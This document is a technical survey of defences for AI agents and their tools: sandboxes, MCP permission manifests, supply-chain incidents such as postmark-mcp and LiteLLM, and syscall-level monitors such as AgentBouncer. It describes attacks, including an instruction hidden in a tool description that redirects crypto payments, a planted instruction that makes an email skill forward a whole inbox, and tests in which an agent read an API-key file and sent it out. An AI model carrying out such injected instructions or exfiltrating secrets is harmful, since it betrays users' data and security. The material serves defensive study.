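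*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five products on one server with their default settings. It checked whether a seccomp filter restricts the component between the sandboxed code and the host. It also counted how many of 14 kernel features exploited in past attacks were reachable from the sandboxed code.

| Product | Design | System calls the filter allows | Features reachable, of 14 |
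|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | No filter | 11 |
| gVisor | Separate kernel as a program | 84 | 5 |
| E2B | microVM | 55 | 7 |
| Microsandbox | microVM | No filter | 11 |
| Arrakis | microVM | Not determined; the filter covers 32 of 33 threads | 12 |

An attacker who can reach a feature may not be able to exploit it, and one who exploits a microVM's kernel is still inside the virtual machine. The 11 reachable features in Microsandbox are therefore less alarming than the 11 in Daytona, where code reaches the host's kernel directly. But the three microVM products differ from each other by as many as five features, which a buyer who knows only the design would miss. Andronchik and Lokhmakov deliberately give no overall ranking.

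Anthropic uses a different strength of isolation for each of three products. On claude.ai, the model's code runs on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. Claude Code runs on a developer's computer and uses the operating system's controls, through Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. Its sandbox permits reads, limits writes to the workspace and denies network access by default. Sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%, because the agent can work freely within those limits.

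The third product, Claude Cowork, is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command. Anthropic gave it a full virtual machine that can access only the folders the user selects and its own settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain.

Each design had gaps in coverage. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can get it to run a command outside the sandbox. In three vulnerabilities reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, code in a project folder ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Saltzer and Schroeder included start-up in complete mediation for this kind of reason.

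Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could grant exceptions. But the product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host and left only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some need to interact with other programs there. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine does not confine them. Across all three products, the established filters and virtual machines held, and the failures were in components Anthropic had written itself, including a proxy that let data out through an approved domain.

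### AgentBound and permission manifests

The tool servers that Anthropic moved use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, which the agent uses by exchanging messages with the server. Many servers run on the user's machine as subprocesses of the agent, with the agent's full permissions. Because they are already separate processes, a sandbox can give each server its own limits without splitting up the agent.

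Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, take their method from Android, where an app comes with a manifest that lists the permissions it needs. AgentBound does the same for MCP servers and enforces the result with a container:

1. The server's developer supplies a manifest, a short file that lists general capabilities such as reading files or making network connections.
2. When the agent starts the server, the user turns each capability into a specific permission, such as reading one folder or contacting one address. AgentBound stops if the agent requests anything that the manifest doesn't cover.
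3. AgentBound starts a Docker container that contains only the approved folders and environment variables.
4. A script in the container downloads and installs the server's package while the network is still open.
5. The script looks up the approved hosts, adds their addresses to a firewall and blocks all other traffic.

The server itself needs no changes. If the help-desk tools were MCP servers, the reports server would receive the API key and access to one host, and the notes server would receive neither. The order of steps 4 and 5 is a weak point, because any code a package runs during installation runs before the firewall is in place.

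Existing servers have no manifests, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers. Of these servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access, 79.6% needed environment variables and 74.1% needed to read files. A manifest will therefore seldom rule out network access, and much of the protection comes from the specific hosts and folders that the user approves in step 2. Anthropic found that people approve nearly everything, which is a reason to worry about that step. Developers can reduce the number of approval requests by listing fixed permissions, such as access to the one service that a server always contacts.

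The generated manifests have a reported accuracy of 80.9%, but that figure is based on only 21 developer decisions, 17 of them acceptances. Bühler and colleagues asked the developers of 96 servers to review a manifest, and 74% did not respond. Developers accepted 17.7% of the 96 manifests and rejected 4.2%, with others still under discussion.

In a second, more informative comparison, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched these on 787 of 816 capabilities, or about 96%. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the generated manifest had left out a capability. AgentBound denies whatever a manifest omits, so an omission could stop a server from working but would not give it extra access.

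Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound with a server they wrote to steal a private login key. The server succeeded without AgentBound. When AgentBound blocked its network access, it could read the key but not send it, and when AgentBound also restricted its file access, it could not read the key. They then ran four malicious or vulnerable servers from a public dataset. AgentBound stopped two that secretly changed the host they contacted. One of these posed as a Google Maps tool, and an entry-point check would have received only an ordinary request for a place's details.

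The other two attacks succeeded. One exploited faulty database queries in a server that was allowed to use the database. The other used an instruction hidden in one tool's description to make the model redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool. Among ten other servers, all deliberately vulnerable, AgentBound stopped the attacks in six, and in a seventh the result depended on the method of attack. The attacks it stopped needed a file, command or host outside the permissions, as its design would suggest.

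The containers added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start, depending on the server and the machine. Once the server was running, they added less than a millisecond to a typical operation. An agent usually starts an MCP server once and keeps it running, so a startup delay that Sandlock's developers were trying to avoid is acceptable for AgentBound.

### What current coding-agent sandboxes offer

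According to *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), the coding agents Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox by October 2026. Developers can also run an agent inside a separate sandboxing product. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares four: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell.

The four products differ mainly in which kernel the agent's code calls. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies nono, which uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, as a shared-kernel sandbox. Microsandbox and Docker Sandboxes are microVMs. Unlike an ordinary Docker container, each Docker Sandbox has its own kernel and a private copy of the Docker engine (Sekaran and Selajev, *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*).

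NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts file access with Landlock and system calls with seccomp, and blocks any outgoing connection that its policy doesn't list. In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, Geiger (2026) recommends combining OpenShell with Red Hat's OpenShift sandboxed containers, because neither covers every threat alone.

nono has also begun to address the problem of several tools sharing one set of limits. Its restrictions last for the life of the process, but a newer feature gives each tool call its own narrower authority, as Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, takes another route with three prototypes that leave the choice of agent open. Claude Code, Codex or Pi can send every command to a Linux sandbox that sees only the folders and hosts the user allows.

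How well these products work depends heavily on their settings. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported testing four sandboxes, two of them TNG's own, against six kinds of attack by agents. None blocked every attack. Claude Code's sandbox stopped writes outside the project, but the agent read a file of API keys and sent it to an outside host. That conflicts with Anthropic's description of a network closed by default. TNG ran every sandbox in "bypass mode" to test only its enforcement, which may explain the difference. On Linux, nono could not protect an individual secrets file inside a folder the agent was allowed to read. TNG's container protected the host but let the agent delete everything inside the container.

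A sandbox also has to cover every tool. NVIDIA warns that many products sandbox only command-line tools, while file editing, MCP servers and start-up scripts run outside it. Zed sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools and leaves the others to application-level permissions. If Bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Zed may run a command without the sandbox and show a warning in the tool's output. Sandboxes can therefore also fail Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked, because the kernel enforces the sandbox's rules on every process it covers, but the application often decides which processes those are.

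Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. Prasakis informally surveyed 68 people who use coding agents, and fewer than 40% ran them in one. The respondents came from Prasakis's own professional network and university, where people probably know more about sandboxes than most users do.

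## Does approved tool code do only what the check saw?

Both camps accept that an entry-point check controls which tools start, but they disagree about how often a tool's actual effects, E(t, v), go beyond the effects the policy's author expected, D(t, v). Agenra's designers, for example, assume that tools perform only their declared effects, while NVIDIA's engineers assume that an approved tool may start almost anything.

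### A file-writing tool that also sends metrics

Adam and colleagues, most of them at Brown University, illustrate the problem with a tool called `write_file`. According to its description, which a model reads when choosing a tool, it writes content to a file at a given path. The function does this, but first it sends the tool's name and the length of the content to a metrics service. The researchers modelled this addition on a recent data leak in OpenClaw.

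The formatting library in the earlier sandbox example did much the same to `save_note`. In simplified code, with the library called `notefmt`, the two parts look like this:

```python
# written by the agent's developer
def save_note(path, text):
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        f.write(notefmt.tidy(text))

# inside notefmt, written by someone else
def tidy(text):
    metrics.send({"function": "tidy", "size": len(text)})
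    return text.strip()
```

When the model calls `save_note` to save a note about ticket 4127, the entry-point check approves the call because the employee, the session and the path all satisfy its rule. `save_note` then calls `tidy`, which opens a connection. D contains one effect, the new file, while E also contains a message to the metrics service.

A better rule about the arguments wouldn't help, because the path and the text are the same whether or not `tidy` contains the metrics line. A rule that tests only those values must give the same result in both cases. "May not use the network" was an assumption about the code, and one update to `notefmt` can make it false.

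This message contains only a length, which is harmless for most notes. Adam and colleagues point out that even logging a length may leak private data when the user is editing a closed-source project. The library's author could also change a few characters of its code to send the whole text, and the check would still approve the call.

### Telemetry, careless design and hostile code

Telemetry collected in good faith is the mildest cause of a gap between what the check saw and what the code does. The library reports which functions people use to its maker, who may even document this somewhere. An accurate tool description would solve much of the problem, because the application could then avoid the tool when the data is sensitive.

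Careless design is harder to fix with a description. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, study agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. In their example, a skill that analyses a code repository also collects files describing the user's environment, some of which may contain secret keys, and sends its report to an outside address. This is appropriate if the user asked for the report to go there, but excessive if they wanted a summary of recent changes kept on their own machine. The developer meant no harm but wrote one broad routine for both requests.

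Whoever writes hostile code makes its description false on purpose. In September 2025 Koi, a security company, reported a malicious MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The server let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. According to Koi, the server's publisher had copied Postmark's own public code, and the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put a hidden recipient on every email. Postmark and OSV's public malicious-package record *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) both confirm that the package impersonated Postmark and that the backdoor arrived in that version.

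The amount of mail the publisher collected is unknown. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads, but some of those may not have led to working installations. Koi suggests 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but calls its impact figures guesswork.

A model using this tool would supply a recipient, a subject and a message, and a rule that allowed email only to known customers would approve them. The tool added the extra recipient after that check. A sandbox that let the tool contact only Postmark's servers would probably have failed too, because the hidden recipient was part of the same request as the legitimate email. To stop the email at the sandbox boundary, software would have had to read the outgoing request and compare its recipients with those in the tool call.

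### How dependencies widen the gap

Most developers choose their libraries deliberately, but each library depends on others, which depend on more. A library may accept a range of versions of each dependency, and the package manager usually picks the newest one that fits, so the full set is often settled only at installation. Two installations of the same agent a week apart can therefore contain different code. Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues (2026), in *ZitPit*, warn that it is not enough for developers to fix the exact versions of only the packages they name themselves, because transitive dependencies and build tools can fetch more code afterwards.

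Some of this code runs before any tool does. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a package that posed as the official MCP server for the Postgres database. Its installation script ran automatically and sent out the machine's name. The script would have run even if the developer who installed the package never let an agent use it.

The most serious recent case combined all of these problems. LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' models. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, reports more than 95 million downloads a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's release system used Trivy for security scanning, according to its *Security Update* (2026), and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed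 through Trivy. The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) reports that an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor pulled in the malicious version as a transitive dependency, without the company's engineers choosing to install it. The package included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran in every Python program in that environment. The company discovered the attack because a bug made the code launch copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer investigated. Without that bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

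In the help-desk agent, this code would have run before the first line of the agent's own code. It looked for secrets like the API key in the agent's environment. No tool call would have taken place yet, so the entry-point check would have had nothing to approve or refuse.

Reading the source code in LiteLLM's public repository would not have helped either, because the attackers had uploaded their version straight to PyPI. FutureSearch found no matching release in the repository. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. At the average download rate, that would be nearly 90,000 downloads, although many would have been automated and some would have requested older versions. Users of the official Docker image were not affected, because it pins its dependencies to exact versions. However, a pinned package also misses security fixes until someone updates it.

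A simple calculation shows why the number of packages matters. Let p be the probability that a given package does something outward that the developer didn't expect during, say, a year. The probability that it doesn't is 1 − p. If the packages are independent, the probability that none of n packages does is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one surprise is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

As an illustration with invented values, n = 60 packages and p = 0.1% give a result of about 5.8%. The result depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured well. It is about 0.6% at p = 0.01% and about 45% at p = 1%.

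Real packages aren't independent, because they share maintainers, build tools and registries. PyPI, for example, links the LiteLLM attack and a similar one on the package telnyx to the same exploited scanner. For the same p, this correlation usually lowers the chance of at least one surprise but makes a surprise more likely to involve several packages. However strong the correlation, the chance of at least one surprise can't exceed n × p, or 6% in this illustration. The formula also assumes that p is the same for every package, which is clearly false when one library has a single volunteer maintainer and another has a security team.

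### Checking system calls against the task

If a tool call can't reveal a tool's effects, a defence can examine the effects and use the call as context. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) does this for software engineering agents. In one of its examples, an attacker supplies a tool called `validate_patch`, which correctly checks that a proposed code change is well formed. The tool then deletes a system file that holds group passwords, but both the call and its result look normal.

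AgentBouncer handles such a tool as follows:

1. When a tool starts, the agent gives AgentBouncer the user's task, the tool call and the reason the model stated for making it.
2. The kernel pauses the tool's requests to use files, start or stop programs, or open connections, and passes them to AgentBouncer. A proxy decrypts web requests so that AgentBouncer also has their addresses and contents.
3. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a match in a fixed list of 60 permissions, such as reading shared system libraries. It also looks for an earlier approval of the whole folder or site.
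4. If it finds none, a language model judges whether the operation is safe and whether the task needs it. It must refuse anything unsafe. The less obvious the need, the more certain it has to be that the operation is safe.
5. A refused operation fails with a permission error. The tool can continue, and the agent's model receives a note about the refusal.

In the example, AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion. The tool still validated the patch, and the agent finished its task. The malicious tool could not switch AgentBouncer off, because the two ran in separate containers.

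Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer against 85 attack goals, including stealing credentials, deleting system files and opening remote access to the machine. They tried each goal in four ways, for a total of 340 attacks, while the agent worked on real programming problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The attacker either put an instruction in the task, supplied a tool with hidden behaviour, planted a script on the machine and told the agent to run it, or hid code in the project that would run during its tests. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% with no defence to 10.59%.

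The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded by each route. The last column is the share of programming tasks solved when there was no attack.

| Defence | What it examines | Instruction in task | Hidden in tool | Planted script | Hidden in project | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 97.65% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 71.47% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The opening prompt | 50.59% | 100.00% | 87.06% | 98.82% | 75.29% |
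| AgentSpec | Tool calls, with fixed rules | 5.88% | 89.41% | 0.00% | 20.00% | 63.53% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 34.12% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 67.06% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, with a classifier | 0.00% | 12.94% | 15.29% | 17.65% | 1.18% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they occur | 16.47% | 50.59% | 25.88% | 42.35% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they occur | 12.94% | 7.06% | 15.29% | 7.06% | 72.94% |

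Attacks hidden in a tool most closely resemble the metrics call in `save_note`. Drift, which compares each tool call with a plan for the task, stopped none of them. AgentSpec's fixed rules did slightly better, but only because they wrongly blocked so much ordinary work that the agent sometimes never reached the malicious tool. LlamaGuard-Tool let few attacks through, but it also blocked about 72% of harmless calls, so the agent solved almost nothing. None of these defences could distinguish a good call to `validate_patch` from a bad one, because the calls were identical.

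When the attack was an instruction in the task, two of the defences that examine tool calls beat AgentBouncer, because the harmful command appeared in the call itself. AgentSpec's figure is inflated, since its rules were written for the collection that supplied these attacks. Even so, the result agrees with the earlier evidence from Progent that checking tool calls works well when the model has been fooled.

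AgentSentinel also monitors what happens on the machine, but it stops the process only after the event. In 24 attacks, the full damage had occurred by then.

AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each task, increasing time by 79% and cost by 38%. An agent working on a programming problem made about 28,000 requests that needed a decision, of which the language model had to judge only eight. Joos and Pradel calculate that without the fixed list and the stored decisions, the model's judgements would have taken 25.5 hours per task and cost about $13. Mistaken refusals affected 3.42% of harmless tool calls but caused only 0.25% to fail, because most programs keep working after a single refused operation.

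Most of the 36 successful attacks took steps that don't look harmful in isolation, such as reading a sensitive file and doing nothing more with it. In others, the code added a malicious line to a shell start-up file, and the judging model received the file's name but not the new line. Attackers can also try to persuade the judging model. Attacks succeeded more often through the two routes that placed text in the user's task (14.12%, compared with 7.06% for the others), although most of the extra successes were not clearly harmful actions.

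In one test attack that closely resembled telemetry, the hidden code read a configuration file and posted it to a host with "telemetry" in its name. The judge allowed the read on three of the four routes and refused the upload on all four. It might well refuse a legitimate metrics call too, because the evidence would be similar. `save_note` could still write its note, as long as the library tolerated the error.

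Joos and Pradel did not compare AgentBouncer with an ordinary process sandbox. Their closest test removed the language model and refused everything outside the fixed list. This stopped every attack but cut the share of tasks solved to 8.24%, mainly because the list didn't let the agent change the project's files. Any sensible sandbox for a coding agent would allow that, so the result is little evidence of how well a sandbox would do. They accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. The help-desk agent fits that description, because deciding whether `save_note` may open a connection doesn't require a language model.

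### Vetting the code beforehand

A defender of the entry-point check could reply that someone should examine a tool's code before approving it. If the examination establishes that the tool does nothing beyond its description, the check relies on a tested fact instead of an assumption.

Adam and colleagues propose a version of this. Without running the tool's code, a program follows every path that execution could take from the tool's entry point. It notes each place where the code can reach a file or the network, and produces a summary that they call a synopsis. The synopsis for `write_file` has three entries. The first two record that the path and the content can each affect what the tool writes to disk. The third records that the content can also affect what the tool sends over the network, which exposes the metrics call. The application receives the synopsis when it connects to the tool,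 so it can refuse the tool whenever the session contains sensitive data.

The analysis can't determine which file the tool will write, because the path arrives only at run time. It has to assume that the tool might write anywhere, so an application relying on it would refuse many legitimate calls. The proposal therefore adds what Adam and colleagues call fine-grained sandboxes, which are small wrappers around individual operations inside the tool's code. A process sandbox, by contrast, works from outside the code. Each wrapper receives the policy for the current call and checks the path against it just before the write. The tool's developer has to add the wrappers, and a second pass of the analysis verifies that no operation bypasses them and that no code alters the policy before it reaches them.

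They tested a prototype on three scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. The combined design made the right decision in all six cases. The analysis alone made one mistake, refusing a legitimate write because it couldn't determine the location. A single sandbox around the whole tool server, with one fixed policy, was right in only three cases, no better than having no protection. It let the hidden metrics call through because its policy didn't block the network. Six hand-picked cases can't establish an error rate, but they show that a process sandbox stops hidden telemetry only if its policy denies that process the connection.

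This kind of vetting works best against its main targets, careless developers and misleading descriptions. It depends on the server running the same code that the analysis examined, and LiteLLM's users had no assurance of that. Adam and colleagues suggest hardware-backed proof of which program is running. Even with that proof, this kind of analysis could miss LiteLLM's start-up file and the fake Postgres server's installation script, because it starts from the tool's entry point and both ran without anyone calling a tool. The prototype also handles only tools written in Rust. A Python program can decide what to call while it runs, so the analysis would have to refuse more legitimate calls to remain reliable.

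In *ZitPit*, Taylor and colleagues propose vetting new software during installation, with separate permissions to download it, build it without a network, run its tests without secrets and finally run it normally. This would have contained the Postgres script at the build stage. But their system does not yet cover installations from npm or PyPI, and they acknowledge that it can't make a compromised trusted publisher harmless.

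Wu and colleagues collected 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces. *SkillScope* maps the actions that a skill's instructions and scripts can cause, then generates user requests that should trigger the suspicious ones. It runs each request twice, once with the suspicious action removed. It counts an action as over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. By this test, 6,590 skills, or 9.6%, were over-privileged.

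In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, *SkillScope* found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the 100 harmless ones. People who audited 300 of the skills it flagged in the marketplaces estimated that about 94% of the flags there were valid. If it had wrongly flagged harmless marketplace skills at the same rate as in the test, about 3,700 flags, more than half of the total, would have been false alarms. The harmless skills in the test were therefore probably harder to judge than typical ones.

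The excess was in the written instructions of 5,541 skills and in a bundled script in 1,498 (2.2% of all those examined), with some skills in both groups. The model would normally have to make another tool call to act on the written instructions, and an entry-point check could test that call. Once a bundled script starts, however, the check cannot control what it does.

That 2.2% is not an estimate of how often tools have hidden effects, because *SkillScope* compares actions with what a user asked for and so can count an effect that the skill openly describes. It may also miss effects in code that the skill's own scripts call, because it builds its map from the scripts themselves, and Wu and colleagues exclude attacks through unknown flaws in imported packages.

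*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined the text of 1,260 skills and found that 784 contained explicit instructions for an agent to use resources such as files, web pages or outside services. Files were the most common resource, while web pages and outside services together made up 16% of the resources mentioned. Because the count is based on the skills' text, it does not show whether the skills need these resources or what their scripts do.

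They also built a system that gives each skill a list of permissions and checks every tool call against it. Before a shell command runs, a language model reads the scripts and identifies which permissions they require. In tests with 50 skills and three agents, this reduced the success rate of attacks disguised as normal instructions from 35.3% to 20.7%, and of obvious attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. The experimenters automatically approved every request for a declared permission, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks. Some of the remaining attacks used only permissions that the skill legitimately had. For instance, an email skill followed a planted instruction to forward every message in the inbox, for which permission to send email was enough, as with postmark-mcp.

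### What a prevalence study would need to measure

The evidence shows that approved code can exceed its call and that real packages have done so, but not how often this happens. Joos and Pradel planted their attacks, so their figures measure how well defences work, and incident reports don't give the total needed to calculate a rate. A useful study would estimate the share of approved tool calls in ordinary use for which E contains something outside D.

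To do that, the researchers would have to write down D from each tool's description and arguments before anyone looked at its code. They would then record E at the level of system calls and decrypted network requests. The record would have to include child processes, installation and program start-up, since two of the malicious packages acted there. The sample should reflect how often people use each tool, because marketplaces contain many skills that hardly anyone runs. The researchers would also need to repeat the measurements after updates, because anyone who tested only version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have found nothing wrong.

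They should report telemetry, careless design and hostile code separately, along with what data left the machine. In a single total, a message containing a note's length would count the same as the theft of every password on a server. The count of hostile code would still be a minimum, because malicious code can delay its effects or behave differently when it detects a test, as Taylor and colleagues note.

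Hostile packages are also so rare that researchers would need a large sample to find one. If one tool in a thousand had a hidden effect, the formula above implies that they would have to examine about 3,000 independently chosen tools for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

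## Can a check protect itself from code in the same process?

When `notefmt` sent its metrics, it bypassed the entry-point check, which broke Anderson's condition that the monitor is always invoked. The check itself still worked, since `allowed` gave the right answer about `save_note` and would have done so for the next tool call. A library in the same process could also alter the check so that it approves calls the policy forbids, which would break Anderson's condition that the monitor is tamper-proof.

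Code that tampers with the check can do more damage than code that bypasses it. A bypass affects only what that code does itself, but tampering can change the outcome of every later call, including calls to other tools and on behalf of other users. Code that tampers with the check can also falsify the audit log if the logging code runs in the same process.

This kind of interference is usually deliberate, but it can happen by accident. *PEP 578*, a Python design document (Dower, 2018), describes how a developer who names a script `random.py` can make Python load it instead of the standard `random` module. A file with the same name as a policy module could displace that module in the same way.

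### What code in one Python process can reach

In the help-desk agent, the function `allowed`, the table of tools and the list of people who may save notes are ordinary Python objects. Any code in the process can look up a loaded module and replace its contents. Programmers call this monkey patching, and test suites and performance monitors rely on it. Dower lists it among the operations that a security team might want to watch, along with inspecting the frames of running functions, which hold their local variables, and reading arbitrary memory through Python's interface to C libraries.

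Python permits all of these operations because they have legitimate uses. A developer can mark a variable as private with a leading underscore, but Python doesn't enforce this convention. Many Python packages also contain native extensions, which are libraries of compiled machine code. These can read and write the process's memory without going through the interpreter, so no rule written in Python can restrain them.

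Credentials are even more exposed than the check. The malicious LiteLLM versions collected environment variables, and the help-desk agent's API key is stored in one. Moving the key into a Python variable would not protect it, because hostile code in the same process could read it there too. Even a tamper-proof check would not protect the key, because a thief could use it from another computer, where the agent's check never runs. The developer has to keep the key out of any process that runs code they don't trust.

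Limits that the kernel enforces are much harder to alter, because the kernel stores them in memory that the process can't write to. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, chose to test the sandbox nono on coding agents mainly because the kernel enforces nono's restrictions.

### Isolation by the language runtime

Some engineers think there is an alternative to trusting everything in a process or splitting it into several. They argue that `notefmt` can reach `allowed` because Python permits it, and that another runtime could prevent it. A runtime that controls every memory reference and outside call its code makes can put boundaries inside one process. These boundaries can be much finer than a process sandbox's, separating one library from another. They can also preserve the meaning of a request, because the values that cross them are still names and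 text rather than addresses and bytes.

The oldest version of this idea is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. McCann (2026), in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, traces it from work by Dennis and Van Horn in 1966 to Miller's object-capability model of 2006, in which a program can affect only what it has received a reference to. The note-writing tool would look like this:

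```python
def save_note(folder, name, text):
    folder.write(name, notefmt.tidy(text))
```

Here `folder` is an object whose only power is to write files under `/notes`. `tidy` receives only a string, so it can shorten the text but has no object through which to send it anywhere. This design also makes the confused deputy problem easier to solve. Hardy's compiler would have received a reference to the debugging file from the user, and a user without access to the billing file could not have supplied a reference to it.

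Python can express this design but can't enforce it, because `tidy` can still import a network library. Enforcement requires a language in which code can't forge references, read another object's private state, or get powerful objects from global variables.

Hardened JavaScript turns an existing language into one of this kind. In ordinary JavaScript, all libraries share the built-in objects, so one library can change how arrays behave for all the others. Hardened JavaScript freezes these objects when the program starts, then runs each library in a compartment with its own global variables. The compartment includes basic objects for numbers and text, but it can't reach files or the network unless the application gives it access. Compartments still share a thread and a pool of memory, so a hostile library could stall the agent with an endless loop. Hardened JavaScript doesn't restrict native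 extensions, so the application must either withhold them or trust them.

### WebAssembly components

WebAssembly is a portable bytecode to which compilers can translate programs in C, Rust, Go and other languages. McCann describes how it restricts code:

1. Each module lists its imports, which are the outside functions it needs.
2. The host, the program that runs the module, supplies those functions when it loads the module.
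3. The runtime rejects a module that refers to any import it hasn't declared.
4. The module works in its own bounded block of memory, with no pointers to the host's memory and no direct system calls.

The Component Model, a newer standard, lets developers combine such modules. *Write Once, Instrument Anywhere* (2026) describes a component's "world" as the interfaces that it imports and exports, with types such as strings, lists and records. A component written in Go can call one written in Rust through such an interface without sharing memory, as *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) explains. The world for `save_note` might be:

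```
world notes-tool {
    import notes: interface {
        write: func(name: string, text: string) -> result<_, string>;
    }
    export save-note: func(name: string, text: string) -> result<_, string>;
}
```

The developer compiles `notefmt` into this component along with the tool. The metrics code in `notefmt` needs a network import, which isn't in the world, so the build fails or the host refuses to load the component. The policy and the API key are in the host's memory, where the component can't reach them. The host can also check each call to `write`, so the check runs when the write happens and covers every library in the component.

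*Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) takes this approach further, for programs that a language model writes to combine several service calls. The server runs each program in WebAssembly and lets it call only one outside function, which takes an endpoint, its arguments and the kind of effect. The program can affect the outside world only through that function, so a check placed there always runs, and the program cannot tamper with it even though they share a process.

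Shishenko's *The capability ceiling* describes ACT, which runs third-party agent tools as WebAssembly components. A tool's author declares the files and network hosts the tool needs, and the person running it separately grants access. The WebAssembly host allows only access that is both declared and granted, so a careless grant can't exceed the declaration. ACT also checks every redirect against the same rules and checks the IP address behind a host name before connecting. However, a broad declaration does little to limit a tool. Shishenko's example database tool declares read and write access to any path, which leaves the user to set all the limits on its file access.

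McCann gives the fullest argument for why the restriction has to be in the compiled format. In the system McCann discusses, a step in an agent's workflow returns a directive instead of acting directly. The directive is a piece of data, such as "write this text to this path", which a central interpreter checks and carries out. If a step can't act on its own, it has no hidden effects, and we no longer have to assume that E stays within D.

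An earlier version ran on the virtual machine for Erlang and Elixir and enforced the rule by examining which modules each step imported. McCann identifies five ways for a hostile author to evade that analysis, including starting another program and loading a native library. Better analysis can catch more of them, but Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will perform input or output. In the WebAssembly version, steps can import only functions from a list of harmless ones. A signed certificate ties each compiled step to its list of imports, and the runtime verifies the certificate before loading the step.

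Verification took about 40 microseconds, and a complete planning cycle took under 400. McCann tested four steps, proved the security properties without machine checking, and assumed that five components of the runtime are correct. A bug in one of these components could expose the host's memory.

The practical obstacle is existing code. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) presents a tool that tests MCP servers for leaks. It runs portable tools in WebAssembly, but it runs unmodified servers as ordinary programs and exchanges messages with them. A developer can compile the Python interpreter to WebAssembly, but must also compile any native extensions. If `save_note` and `notefmt` share one interpreter inside one component, the component isolates them from outside code but not from each other.

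### Memory protection keys

Hardware can also divide a process, and this is the only one of the four approaches that doesn't depend on how the tool was written or compiled. On recent Intel and AMD processors, the kernel can label each page of a process's memory with one of 16 keys. A processor register records which keys' pages the current thread may read or write. An agent could store its policy and API key on pages that share one key, allow access to those pages while the check runs, and remove it before the tool starts. A native extension that then tried to read the API key would cause a fault.

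Programs change the register with an ordinary instruction, which makes switching fast but also lets any machine code in the process open a closed key. A secure design must therefore ensure that untrusted code contains no usable copy of the instruction and can't create one. It must also block the kernel interfaces that can read a process's memory without checking the register. In standard Python, the developer would probably have to write the check as a separate native component, because the interpreter needs access to every Python object no matter which library it is running.

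Even then, the keys protect only memory. `notefmt` could not read the policy, but it could still open a connection and send its metrics.

| Approach | What the code still shares | What it can't reach | Native extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object capabilities | Memory pool and any objects passed to it | Anything it has no reference to | Escape the rules |
| Hardened JavaScript | Thread, memory pool and frozen built-in objects | Files and network, unless supplied | Escape the rules |
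| WebAssembly components | The process and its runtime | Host memory, system calls and undeclared imports | Must be recompiled or trusted as part of the host |
| Memory protection keys | The process's files, network access and system calls | Memory under a closed key | Covered, if they can't reopen the key |

### Java's Security Manager

Java is the most thorough test of isolation inside a general-purpose runtime. Its Security Manager dates from the first release, when browsers ran small downloaded programs called applets. According to *JEP 411* (2021), OpenJDK's proposal to retire the Security Manager, Java then had only eight core packages, so library code could feasibly consult the Security Manager before each sensitive operation. Java 1.2 extended the scheme from applets to all code, which would start with no permissions and receive only those it needed.

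Java's Security Manager was much better placed than an agent's entry-point check because it ran before a connection was opened and examined the permissions of all the code that had led to the request. In a Java version of the help-desk agent, `notefmt`'s metrics call would have failed if `save_note`, `notefmt` or the metrics library lacked network permission.

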